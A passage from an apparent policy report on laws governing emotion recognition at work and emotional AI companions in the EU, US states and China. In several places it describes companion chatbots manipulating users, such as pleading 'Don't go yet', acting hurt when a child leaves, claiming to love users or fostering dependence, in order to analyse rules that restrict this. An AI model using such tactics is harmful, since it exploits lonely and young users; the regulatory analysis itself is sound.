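Patty is clearly a workplace surveillance tool under California's definition, because it collects employees' communications. Counting polite words is probably still legal there, because a count does not attribute any emotion to the employee who says them. The EU ban would probably not apply either. The Commission allows a broadcaster to count its newsreaders' smiles, and a word count does not even use biometric data.

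The answer changes if the software analyses how employees speak. Burger King's chief digital officer, Thibault Roux, said the company was "iterating" on capturing tone of voice, according to The Shortcut's *Burger King has launched a war on manners*. Inferring friendliness from tone would use biometric data, and the Commission does not let companies avoid the ban by calling an emotion an attitude. Describing Patty as a coaching tool would not help much, because the Commission's exception for training applies only if the results cannot affect an employee's assessment, and Patty reports to managers. California's law would probably apply too, although Burger King could argue that friendliness is a way of behaving, not an emotional state. Reporting only a team average would be a weak defence under either law if the software first scored each employee.

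California would probably prohibit a language model that reads only the transcript and flags employees who seem irritated with customers, while the Commission's reading of the EU ban would allow it. European employees would have to rely on the AI Act's other requirements and on data-protection law.

### What data-protection law adds

The GDPR covers all personal data, so it applies whether an employer infers an employee's mood from her emails or from her voice. The employer needs a legal basis for the analysis, must tell her about it and may not freely reuse the results for other purposes.

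In 2022 the Hungarian data protection authority applied these rules to Budapest Bank, which had used AI to infer customers' and employees' emotions from their voices. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the authority found that the bank had breached several of the GDPR's main principles and fined it. The authority also ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions as part of its voice analysis, though the bank could presumably continue to analyse voices for other purposes if it otherwise complied.

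Under the GDPR, a company that relies on its own legitimate interests must weigh them against those of the people whose data it uses. The authority said the bank had to do this separately for customers and employees, because employees are in a subordinate position. The AI Act's later workplace ban is based on much the same reasoning. But under the GDPR, an authority must consider each employer's purpose and safeguards, so another bank with a better justification might persuade a different authority.

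The Hungarian authority treated the voice data as ordinary personal data that called for closer scrutiny because of the risks of AI. It did not explicitly classify them as biometric under the GDPR, whose definition covers only data that can identify a person. The GDPR's stricter rules on biometric data would therefore not normally apply to software that detects anger in a voice without identifying the speaker.

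The GDPR's narrower definition of biometric data could also weaken the AI Act. Recital 14 of the Act says its concept of biometric data should be interpreted "in the light of" the GDPR's, but the Commission's guidelines use the Act's own, broader wording. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that many emotion recognition systems would fall outside the workplace ban if the Court of Justice instead required data that can identify someone.

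An inference may still receive extra protection because of what it reveals. *Governing Mental-State Inference* (Horiuchi, 2026) notes that the GDPR protects inferences about health, religion and political opinions more strictly, and that data can qualify even if they reveal them only indirectly. A depression score might count as health data, but an irritation score probably would not.

The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. European regulators say that a token human review does not exempt a decision from this rule; the reviewer must have the competence and authority to change it. In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Similar reasoning might apply to a vendor that scores job applicants' emotions for an employer.

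### Rules tied to the source of the data

Horiuchi, of Rikkyo University in Tokyo, gives the example of a job applicant whom software classifies as "emotionally unstable". In one case the software uses brain signals recorded by a wearable device, and in the other it uses the applicant's writing and old social-media posts. A law on neural data might cover only the first case, even though the employer, the label, the accuracy and the hiring decision are the same in both.

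A 2024 amendment to California's consumer privacy law, SB 1223, added neural data to the list of sensitive personal information but expressly excluded anything a company infers from non-neural data. Colorado's 2024 law is narrower in one respect, because it covers neural data only as part of "biological data", a category limited to data used or intended to be used for identification. A headband used to infer mood but not to identify anyone could fall outside that law, much as emotional voice analysis falls outside the GDPR's definition of biometric data. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to require that legislation especially protect brain activity and the information that comes from it, but the provision sets no general rules for inferences from other sources.

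AB 1883 has the same problem in its second prohibition. Emotiv sells employers headsets that record brain activity and presents them as a way to understand a worker's "true mental and cognitive state". A Californian employer may not use such a headset to measure a worker's concentration, because it collects neural data, but could use a webcam to estimate concentration unless a court decides that concentration is an emotional state. It is also unclear what counts as neural data. Sweating depends on peripheral nerves, so a wristband that measures skin conductance might be collecting neural data, or only information from which one could infer nerve activity.

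There are still good reasons to treat brain data differently. Collecting it may require an implanted device, and some devices can act on the nervous system as well as record it. Brain activity is also harder to withhold than a social-media post. A law limited to neural data gives companies a fairly clear boundary, which they would lose if the law covered every observation that reveals something about a person's mind.

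UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, addressed this problem in its Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which member states adopted in November 2025. Paragraph 17 applies the same ethical principles to neural, indirect neural and non-neural data that allow inferences about mental states. Other paragraphs call for tiered, risk-based regulation and ask governments to consider treating all three kinds of data as sensitive. They also recommend safeguards against requiring such data for access to a service and against using it for targeted advertising without consent. The Recommendation is not binding, and Horiuchi notes that it does not specify who owes which duties or when they begin.

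### Horiuchi's source-neutral trigger

Horiuchi proposes to regulate the attribution of mental states instead of the data. His rules would cover any score, label, profile or other representation that technology produces or shapes, if someone can link it to a person and it is presented or used as evidence of how that person thinks, feels or intends to act. A heart-rate reading would be covered only once software turned it into a measure of anxiety. Calling a measure "engagement" would not exempt a company that used it as evidence of a worker's state of mind. A score could be covered without being correct, and an employer might have to discard one because nobody had validated it.

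His proposal distinguishes harm from inferences that are wrong from harm caused by inferences that are accurate enough to exploit. A company would therefore need to test its software and also limit what it does with the results. Seven questions determine how strict the duties are, including whether the inference is secret, whether it affects a major decision and whether the person can refuse without serious disadvantage. The possible outcomes are:

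- **Tier 1** is for voluntary uses with no major consequences, such as a mood diary that keeps its data on the user's phone. The provider must explain the limits of its inferences, allow deletion and by default share nothing.
- **Tier 2** covers continuous monitoring, invasive sensors and vulnerable users, among other cases. It adds validation, tests on different groups of people and an easy way to pause the system.
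- **Tier 3** applies to major decisions about matters such as employment, credit or policing, to inferences that people cannot realistically refuse and to errors that would be serious and hard to reverse. It requires independent review and, where feasible, an equivalent option without the inference.
- **Presumptive prohibition** applies to systems that infer a mental state and, without consent, use it to steer a person's body, treatment, communication or important choices. It also applies when an inference is secret or practically impossible to refuse, concerns a core attribute such as mental health, and serves a major decision or manipulation.

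This scheme would be more permissive than the existing bans towards employers that openly score their staff for irritation and use the scores in appraisals. This practice would probably fall into Tier 3, because a momentary reaction is not a core attribute. Horiuchi does not want to displace stricter laws, so the EU and Californian bans would continue to apply.

Horiuchi's own example, the "emotionally unstable" applicant, is hard to classify. He puts it in Tier 3, but an applicant who refuses the test may lose any chance of the job, and emotional instability could well count as a core attribute. The practice would then be presumptively prohibited unless the employer offered another way to apply. Horiuchi concedes that terms such as "substantial disadvantage" require judgement and that nobody has tested his thresholds empirically.

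Horiuchi takes most seriously the objection that the law should regulate only harmful activities and uses. A legislator can ban secret manipulation, or the use of mood scores in hiring, without creating a new legal category for mental-state inferences. Such a ban also works when software acts on an inference without storing it, as when a voice model changes its tone for an upset caller. Horiuchi accepts that rules on use should take priority wherever legislators can define the harmful act directly, but he argues that they come too late for some purposes. By the time an employer relies on a score, the vendor may have sold it to other companies or lost the records of how it was produced. Duties that begin earlier would let people correct or challenge the score before anyone used it against them.

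AB 1883 supports the objection for workplaces. Its ban on emotion inference applies to a defined use and appears to cover every source of data without tiers. Horiuchi's trigger would add more where no such ban exists, such as when a consumer app infers that its users are depressed and sells that information to an insurer.

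## Laws that make chatbots say they are artificial

Legislators have mostly responded to AI that displays emotion with disclosure rules. These rules let a chatbot sound as sympathetic as its maker likes, as long as people are told they are talking to software. The EU applies this duty to almost any AI system that converses with people, while American states have mostly limited it to companion chatbots. The EU, New York and California do not require the notice to cover whether the chatbot's apparent feelings are real.

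### Article 50(1) of the AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) has required providers to design interactive AI systems so that people know they are dealing with AI. The purpose is to help people make informed decisions, avoid relying too heavily on the system and judge how far to trust it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) set out four criteria, all of which must hold:

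- The product is an AI system, which excludes out-of-office emails and simple rule-based replies.
- Its provider intends it to interact, meaning that it responds to what a person writes, says or does. A spam filter does not.
- The interaction is direct, so the AI itself communicates with the person.
- The other party is a human being, whether a consumer or a professional, and not another machine.

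If an AI agent answers the bank's caller, its provider must ensure that she is told this at the start. If an employee answers and uses suggestions from an AI tool, the caller need not be told, because her contact with the AI is indirect. The same applies in a text chat when an employee properly reviews the AI's drafts before sending them. A customer may therefore never find out that AI wrote the sympathetic message an employee sent her. A company cannot avoid the duty to inform customers merely because an employee could have stepped in.

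Providers can choose the form of the notice. A chatbot may say in its opening message that it runs on AI, an email may carry a label at the top, and a voice agent may say that it is AI when the call begins. A distinctive tone isn't enough by itself, and neither is a clause in the terms and conditions or a vague reference to an "assistant". The Commission also rejects "this system uses LLMs", because it names a technology without telling users what they are dealing with. If children may use the system, they must be able to understand the notice, and the Commission assumes that any system open to the general public may reach children.

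One prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough. The Commission is wary of "banner blindness", in which people stop noticing messages they see too often. But it considers periodic reminders "likely to be necessary" in riskier situations, such as when users are distressed or may become attached to the system, and it gives AI companions as an example. It does not specify how often the reminders should appear. The system must also disclose that it is AI whenever someone asks about its nature or seems confused about it.

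A system that both reads and displays emotion can require notices from two companies. DLA Piper's *Show your work* (2026) gives the example of an avatar that advises customers on a financial firm's website and analyses their faces and voices for stress. The avatar's provider must ensure customers know the avatar is AI, and the firm must tell them it uses emotion recognition. Article 50 does not require either company to explain that the avatar becomes more soothing when a customer sounds worried.

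### When artificiality is obvious

Providers need not give notice if the use of AI is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. The European Commission limits this exception to cases where there is "almost no doubt left" for an average member of the likely audience. Coding assistants available only to professional developers qualify, as do computer-controlled characters in a single-player game if all players would recognise them as AI. A robotic pet that closely resembles a real animal does not qualify, nor does a consumer helpdesk chatbot, since people may know that chatbots exist and still not recognise one.

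Under the guidelines, a companion company will probably have to tell users that its product is AI, even if it can plausibly argue that a name like "AI friend" makes this obvious. The guidelines list AI companions among the systems that Article 50(1) covers, and they rule out the exception for obvious cases if the public can use a system and its users include vulnerable people to whom its nature is less obvious. Consumer law may also require the company to disclose the use of AI before selling a subscription, even when it is obvious.

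### What the notice leaves out

The notice must convey "the artificial, non-human nature" of the system, but it need not mention feelings. A companion chatbot can therefore introduce itself as an AI and say in its next message that it missed the user all day.

If the user asks "Are you a real person?", the chatbot must disclose that it is AI. It is less clear whether "Do you really love me?" requires the same disclosure. An authority could treat it as a question about the chatbot's nature, but the answer "I'm an AI, and I love you" would still appear to satisfy Article 50(1). The guidelines say that notices should avoid "any risks of deception or manipulation", but in context the phrase concerns how providers tell people that the system is artificial. An authority might still try to apply it to false claims of affection.

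There are practical reasons to keep the notice this narrow. Whether a user is talking to a machine is easy to establish and state. A notice about feelings would have to distinguish a claim to have them from ordinary politeness, and legislators would have to decide what the company should say about a system's inner states. However, the narrow notice gives many users of companion chatbots no new information.

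### New York's companion law

New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025. The New York State Legislature's *Definitions* (2025) describes an "AI companion" as a system designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship, whether intimate, romantic or platonic. It must do this by remembering earlier interactions and preferences, keeping up a dialogue about personal matters, and "asking unprompted or unsolicited emotion-based questions" that go beyond a direct response.

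The condition about unprompted questions makes emotional behaviour part of the legal test. A companion that messages a user to ask whether she still feels lonely would meet it, but a chatbot that waits for her to bring up her loneliness might not, however tenderly it answers. A company could try to take its product outside the law by turning off only these questions. It is unclear whether a question at the end of an answer counts as unprompted, as when a chatbot helps to write a resignation letter and then asks how the user feels about leaving.

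New York's definition of an AI companion also mentions "emotional recognition algorithms", which interpret emotional signals in text, audio or video. This term is broader than the AI Act's "emotion recognition system" because it includes sentiment analysis of text. Mentioning these algorithms has little practical effect, since a system can be an AI companion without them and the law does not require operators to tell users that software is reading their emotions.

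The operator must give notice at the beginning of any interaction, though not more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. According to section 1702 in Counsel Stack's *Notifications*, the notice must state that the user "is not communicating with a human". The requirement covers adults and children, including people who already know this. Someone who opens the app ten times in a day for twenty minutes each time could lawfully see the notice only once, because no session lasts three hours.

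Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* (2025) states that operators must tell users the AI is a computer program unable to feel human emotions, but Section 1702 contains no such requirement. The wording seems to come from a separate bill, A6767. Plainstamp's *New York AI Companion Models* cites that bill for a sample notice ending "It is unable to feel human emotion." That sentence would have directly addressed the companion's apparent affection.

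Operators must also make reasonable efforts to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service, such as the 988 hotline. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, according to Manatt's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. The attorney general can seek an injunction and penalties of up to $15,000 a day, which go to a suicide prevention fund.

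### California's SB 243

California's law, SB 243, has applied since 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human-like features and sustaining a relationship across several interactions. New York's definition depends on what a system's designers meant it to simulate, while California's depends on what the system can do, whether or not it asks unprompted questions.

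California's SB 243 defines chatbots more broadly than New York's law but requires notice in fewer cases. The operator must tell users that the chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into believing it was human. An app labeled as an AI friend on every screen probably doesn't have to give most adults any further notice, and SB 243 sets no interval for reminding them.

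The rules are stricter when the operator knows that a user is a minor. The operator must disclose the use of AI even if no one would be misled. It must remind the minor at least every three hours during continuing interactions that the chatbot is not human and suggest a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. Because these duties depend on actual knowledge, an operator that never learns its users' ages has fewer duties. All operators must warn users that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.

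An operator may not offer a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referrals to a crisis service, and it must publish details of the protocol. From 1 July 2027 it must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many referrals it made, without identifying users, and it must measure suicidal thinking by "evidence-based methods". So in practice both laws require operators to screen conversations for signs of a user's state of mind, although neither state's notice mentions inference.

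Unlike New York, California lets people sue. Anyone injured by a violation can seek an injunction, legal fees and damages of $1,000 per violation or their actual loss, whichever is greater. Users might find it hard to win a claim over a missed notice, because they must first show that it injured them.

Many advocacy groups withdrew their support for SB 243 after legislators, at the industry's request, added exemptions for products such as smart speakers and video games. Another law, SB 1119, followed on 10 September 2026. According to the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2026), it amends the section containing SB 243's notice and crisis duties and adds a chapter on children's safety.

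### The wave of state laws in 2026

Legislators in 34 states introduced about 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and governors had signed 16 by the end of July. These figures come from *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by JCOTS, the Virginia legislature's technology commission. The report also gives 16 as the number of states, but that number may be slightly lower if any state passed more than one bill. Several states modelled their proposals on SB 243. Most proposals combine regular notices with crisis referrals and extra protection for minors, and many would also stop chatbots from presenting themselves as licensed medical professionals.

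The details below on the EU, New York and California come from other sources. For the other states, the table shows only the reminders, with intervals from MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), which covers laws enacted by June.

| Jurisdiction | Trigger | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Direct interaction with an AI system, unless its nature is obvious | At the start and when a user asks or seems confused; periodic reminders for companions, according to the Commission |
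| New York | Any interaction with an AI companion | At the start, up to once a day, and every three hours |
| California (SB 243, 2025 text) | A reasonable person would be misled, or the operator knows the user is a minor | No set interval for adults; every three hours for known minors |
| Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, Rhode Island | Continued use by anyone | Every three hours |
| Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon | Continued use by a minor | Every three hours |
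| Connecticut, Washington | Continued use by anyone | Every three hours for adults, hourly for minors |

The three-hour interval is common, but it is based on how long a session lasts, not how attached the user has become. A teenager who confides in a chatbot for half an hour every night would never reach it. Experiments have tested whether repeated notices change what users believe or feel.

The crisis protocols vary more. Connecticut and Rhode Island extend them to threats of violence against others, and Georgia and Washington include eating disorders. Some states also restrict the emotional display itself by forbidding chatbots to tell minors that they are sentient. New York has since added a separate article on unsafe companion features for minors to its business law.

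### Exemptions and the warm assistant

Most of these laws exempt customer-service bots, business software and characters in video games. MultiState also lists virtual assistants among the usual exemptions. In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* warned that an exemption for web applications in several similar bills could cover popular chatbots from companies such as Meta and Google. In September, McQue's *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (2026) reported that technology companies were still trying to shape state rules to exempt some of their key products.

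Suppose a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT remembers past conversations, speaks in a warm voice and asks how the user is coping with her divorce. In the EU, Article 50(1) covers it regardless of its tone. It may also meet all three conditions of New York's definition, but the New York law exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. Manatt reads the definition as including chatbots that merely act as companions. The word "designed" counts against that reading, although memory and unprompted personal questions are design choices. A company that advertises its assistant's personality would find it harder to use the exemption than one that advertises help with spreadsheets.

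California's law is more likely to cover the assistant. The assistant can meet social needs, and the main exemption applies to bots "used only for" purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance, so it would not cover an assistant that people also confide in. CalMatters (2025) described SB 243 as applying to companies that offer chatbots such as ChatGPT. But since few adults mistake ChatGPT for a person, the company would rarely have to give them a notice. It would mainly need a crisis protocol and the safeguards for known minors.

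The bank's voice agent would be exempt in both states if it only dealt with accounts, however kind it sounded. The exemption might not hold if the bank added a coach that helped customers manage money worries over several months. Before SB 243 became law, Crowell & Moring's *New Calif Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* argued that the bill could cover financial-wellness bots, as well as "study buddies" that encourage students. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, sees a similar risk under Washington's law for companies that use a chatbot to build brand loyalty.

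JCOTS considers the distinction between companions and other chatbots unhelpful for policy, because the same technology and design features create the risks in both. It suggests that Virginia define chatbots broadly and exempt only products with demonstrated safeguards or built-in limits, such as a three-hour cap on sessions or no memory of users between conversations. It also recommends a notice that stays on the screen throughout the conversation. The broad definition would remove most disputes about what a product is for, but it would impose duties on many routine service bots until their operators proved that they qualified for an exemption.

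### Federal bills and pre-emption

Congress appears not to have passed a chatbot disclosure law by early December 2026. The Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act has come furthest. The House of Representatives had passed it by August, but the Senate would also have to pass it. The bill would require chatbots to disclose that they are not human, give minors information about crisis services and remind them to take a break after three hours.

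The GUARD Act, a Senate bill, is much stricter. It would require regular notices, forbid chatbots from claiming to be human and ban minors from using AI companions, with age checks to enforce the ban. Another Senate bill, the CHATBOT Act of Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz, would have AI companies build "family accounts" that let parents control their children's use, according to Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026). JCOTS instead describes it as a bill against advertising chatbots as licensed professionals. Both bills were still at the introductory stage in JCOTS's August table, and each will lapse unless it becomes law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

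Federal pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state laws, could matter more to companies than any of these notices. The SAFE BOTs Act, which a House committee included in the KIDS package, would require chatbots to identify themselves to minors as non-human. As introduced, it would also bar states from regulating the same matters. If that clause became law, it could override the Connecticut and Washington requirements for hourly reminders to minors.

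In December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that discouraged states from passing burdensome AI laws but made an exception for child safety. That exception is one reason several states concentrated on minors. In June 2026, the White House offered to support federal online-safety laws in exchange for blocking state AI laws (Stan, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, 2026). The same month, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a bipartisan draft that would override certain state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

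The draft House bill's wording might spare companion laws. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". New York's notice requirement applies to companies that offer a companion to users, whoever developed the model, so the state could argue that it regulates a service rather than model development. A rule on how developers train a model to express affection would be more vulnerable to pre-emption. Companies may also challenge companion laws on free-speech grounds.

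## Laws that limit simulated affection

A companion chatbot can follow disclosure rules and still tell a user that it will be lonely without her. Some newer laws restrict such messages, or the design features that lead people to depend on chatbots. China has had such rules for users of all ages since July 2026. Washington and Oregon will restrict the use of some tactics on minors from January 2027, and the European Commission has proposed limits for chatbots that minors can use.

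### China's Interim Measures

On 10 April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued the Interim Measures on "anthropomorphic", or human-like, interaction services. The Measures took effect on 15 July. *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the administration supports such services in areas like elderly care but cited possible harm to minors and risks to people's health and safety.

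The Measures cover services offered to the public in China that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication and provide continuing emotional interaction. Such interaction includes care, companionship or support through text, images, sound or video, according to the full Japanese translation in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Customer service, work assistants and educational tools are exempt only if they involve no continuing emotional interaction. A study assistant that a lonely student confides in every night might therefore be covered, even if its maker calls it an educational tool.

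Article 8 forbids providers from excessively pandering to users, inducing emotional dependence or addiction and damaging their real relationships. The translation presents these elements as parts of one violation, so an authority might have to prove all of them. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* instead treats damage to relationships as an alternative to dependence. The difference would matter for a widower who depends on a chatbot but has no close relationships for it to damage.

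Article 10 also bars providers from making it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. Companies rarely write down such a goal, so an authority would probably have to infer it from the service's design or from what the company measures and rewards, such as conversation length.

Other duties apply at particular moments:

- **Leaving.** When a user asks to leave, by clicking, speaking or typing a keyword, the provider must stop the service promptly. It may not prolong the conversation to hold her back, which seems to rule out a plea such as "Don't go yet".
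- **Long sessions.** After every two hours of continuous use, the provider must remind the user of the time. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists this reminder among the duties towards users who show signs of dependence, but the full text applies it to everyone.
- **Signs of dependence.** The provider must remind the user, prominently and as the conversation goes on, that AI is generating the content.
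- **Distress.** If a user's emotions swing to extremes, the chatbot must calm her and encourage her to seek help. If she is clearly at risk of suicide or faces a major financial loss, the provider must intervene and contact her guardian or emergency contact.

These duties require a provider to monitor its users' emotions and respond soothingly to distress, so Chinese law now requires these systems both to read emotions and to display them in response. The Measures give the resulting data some protection. A provider may not train its models on sensitive personal information from conversations without the user's separate consent, unless another law allows it, and users can delete their chat histories.

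The strictest rules concern minors. Providers may not offer them virtual partners or relatives, and children under 14 need a parent's consent for any other service the Measures cover. Providers must also try to identify minors and switch them to a special mode with time limits and reminders of reality. Parents can receive safety alerts, block particular characters and limit spending.

A December 2025 draft would also have barred providers from simulating an elderly user's relatives or acquaintances, according to CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI*. The final text drops that ban and requires providers only to give older users guidance, risk warnings and prompt help.

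In China, a provider must assess the safety of its service before launch, after major changes, and when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. It sends the assessment to the provincial branch of the cyberspace administration, and app stores must check it before they list the app. If no other law sets a penalty, the maximum fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), which applies only if a violation has harmed someone's life or health. New York can seek about the same amount for two days of violations. For Chinese companies, being ordered to suspend the service or removed from app stores is a greater threat than the fine.

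### The July shutdowns

The largest companies responded by removing user-built personas. ByteDance and Alibaba closed them around the July deadline on Doubao and Qwen, which had roughly 345 million and 166 million monthly users in March. Tencent had done the same on Yuanbao on 30 June. All three kept their general assistants. Users had about ten days' notice. Some parents were relieved, but Just Security reports that some users mourned personas modelled on dead relatives, and that others had talked every day for two years to a character they regarded as a lover.

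The Measures did not order these closures. They require a provider to announce in advance that it will stop a service (Article 20), but not to end a relationship gradually. A chatbot's sudden disappearance may badly hurt someone who already depends on it, so a law against dependence ought to cover how a service ends.

ByteDance directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, its dedicated companion app. Maoxiang's privacy policy of 15 July stated only that the platform "may" require age verification, and minors can get around real-name registration by using an adult's number. Smaller companion apps also kept running. Users with the strongest attachments had the most reason to move to these apps, so the closures may have reduced the number of companions on offer more than users' dependence on them.

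Scholars in China, 董 and 汪 (2026), argue in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* that the Measures define the service poorly and leave unclear which companies they bind. They propose separate duties for direct and indirect providers, which might help when one company supplies the model and another the character. They would also consider users' mental condition when identifying vulnerable people, because the Measures rely too heavily on a single criterion. This would protect a severely depressed 30-year-old but would also require companies to learn more about their users' health.

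### An off switch for a robot's emotions

On 2 December 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced plans for a mandatory standard on the ethics of humanoid robots. It would cover robots in close contact with people, for example in elderly care and childcare. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, lists the planned requirements. A robot would have to indicate that it is a robot the whole time it is switched on. It would have to limit "excessive emotional companionship", avoid inducing dependence and get the user's active confirmation before intimate physical contact. It would also need a one-touch control that turns off its emotional mode.

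The ministry is taking comments from 3 to 9 December on the project to write this standard, so nothing is binding yet. *Humanoid robot ethics standard* (Stan, 2026) reports that the ministry regards "the distortion of human-robot emotional bonds" as a threat to dignity. The robot makers UBTech, Unitree and Agibot are helping draft the text. They know what their machines can do, but they have an interest in a loose definition of "excessive".

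Unlike a notice, an off switch would let a user keep a useful robot without its displays of affection. The switch's effect depends on what "emotional mode" means. A manufacturer can easily disable a smile or a sad posture. But if a language model writes the robot's words, the switch could only give the model different instructions, and some warmth from its training would probably remain. The switch would also do little for an attached user who does not want to use it. In a care home, the operator may not want to use it either if residents are calmer with the emotional mode on.

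The Ministry of Science and Technology had issued broader guidelines on robot research two days earlier. Under these guidelines, robots should not hide that they are not human, and developers of robots for children, the elderly and people with disabilities should prevent over-reliance and emotional manipulation, according to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026).

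### The EU's KIDS Act proposal

Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, noted in May that the EU had no legal framework specifically for AI companions. On 17 September, the European Commission proposed the KIDS Act (EU Keeping Internet Digital Spaces Accountable and Trustworthy), which covers social media, video platforms, games and chatbots.

Article 14 of the proposal would require providers to avoid design features and system behaviours that simulate interpersonal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, explains that this duty would apply to both AI companions and "general conversational chatbots" if minors can access them. A company would therefore gain little by arguing that its chatbot is an assistant rather than a companion, though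 that argument could matter a great deal in New York.

Children's use of AI supports this broad reach. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) reports on a June 2026 survey of 970 French 11- to 17-year-olds. Among the 11- and 12-year-olds, 40% used general-purpose AI at least weekly, and 14% of users that age confided in it. A law limited to products sold as companions would not cover many of these conversations.

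Technology Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that chatbots could no longer play the role of "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. The wording Roeingh quotes is narrower. It prohibits simulating a relationship in ways likely to create dependence, and a provider could argue that its friendly character does not do so.

The proposal would also, by default, bar a system from using information from a minor's earlier conversations in later ones, except where safety requires it. Memory helps a chatbot seem like someone who knows the user, but it also lets the chatbot take into account that a child mentioned suicide the night before. The safety exception helps in this case only if the provider keeps earlier conversations, or at least warning signs from them, and decides what is relevant. A tutoring chatbot could not use a record of which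 fractions a child got wrong last week, unless the child or a parent was allowed to change the default.

Social networks and games could not activate a built-in chatbot automatically, display it prominently or encourage minors to use it. Providers would have to assess risks before release and monitor them afterwards, though micro and small enterprises would be exempt from the monitoring. The exemption could cover some small companion apps, even though their business depends on users becoming attached.

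The KIDS Act is still a proposal, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, may change Article 14 considerably before they agree on a text that can become law. Days before the proposal was published, TechSpot's *The European Union wants to ban chatbots and online games for kids*, citing Reuters, described plans for restrictions on under-15s that included chatbots. The Commission then proposed a clear minimum age for social media but took a different approach to chatbots, as Galissaire notes.

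The British government also has to decide which chatbots and features its rules should cover. It plans an age check for chatbots that simulate sexual relationships, and McStay notes that it has also promised to restrict "similar intimate functionalities" for under-18s on chatbots more widely. The law firm CMS reports that under the government's progress statement, mainstream chatbots would have to verify that a user is an adult before enabling sexually explicit features. Critics object that a ban aimed at sexual or romantic chatbots would miss companion apps that foster dependence without sexual or romantic content.

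### Testing for dependency

The KIDS Act would require a chatbot's provider to judge the likelihood of dependence before release. Roeingh points out, however, that the harm may appear only after weeks or months, and that the same design can affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. For example, a chatbot might tell a lonely child that it missed her, remember her quarrel with a friend and invite her to come back tomorrow, and none of these messages would look harmful by itself.

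A company could have testers, or another AI system, pose as a child over hundreds of conversations. This would show whether the chatbot acts sulky when the child leaves or discourages her from seeing friends, but not whether a real child would become dependent on it. A long trial with real children could show that, but it would expose them to a suspected harm, and a laboratory could not reproduce the loneliness or family conflict that makes some users vulnerable.

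After release, a provider can study usage data, but time spent is a poor measure of dependence. Cause is also hard to establish, because loneliness can lead to heavy use as well as result from it. To separate cause from effect, a provider could randomly assign some users a less affectionate version and compare the groups over several months. A small company may not have enough users to do this.

China's requirement to detect dependence in individuals could also lead to many false alarms. If 2% of a million users are dependent, and a provider's software finds 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the others, it would flag 18,000 dependent users and 49,000 who are not dependent. Those errors are tolerable if the only consequence is a pop-up, but not if the company alerts a parent or cuts off the service.

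China's Measures leave the measurement problem unsolved. Their safety assessment covers crisis response, user numbers, hours of use and protection of minors, among other things, but according to Just Security it has no separate category for emotional dependence. In the United States, two House Democrats introduced a bill in July 2026 that would require developers to regularly assess the risk that their chatbots foster emotional dependence (Whitford, 2026).

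Legislators can avoid some of these difficulties by regulating how chatbots behave. A ban on pleading with users who try to leave, for example, is easy to enforce because an inspector can check for it in an afternoon. But such rules cover only the tactics that legislators have thought of.

### Washington and Oregon

Washington's HB 2225 and Oregon's SB 1546 take this approach for minors from 1 January 2027. Just Security reports that, besides imposing reminders and crisis duties, both statutes prohibit specific manipulative tactics towards minors, such as reward loops and messages that simulate abandonment. A reward loop gives a user praise, points or new content in a pattern that keeps her coming back. Simulated abandonment includes an AI companion acting hurt when a child says goodnight.

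These bans do not require proof that a child became dependent. But a child might still grow attached to a companion that is tender, attentive and always available, even if it uses none of the banned tactics. Adults have no comparable protection, so a chatbot may act hurt when a 19-year-old leaves, unless general consumer law forbids it.

Private parties can sue under both the Washington and Oregon statutes, so enforcement depends less on the attorney general's priorities. Washington allows these suits through its Consumer Protection Act, which requires an injury to "business or property". A family that paid for a subscription might qualify, but a child's distress alone probably would not. Oregon gives injured users their own claim to damages, much as California's SB 243 does.

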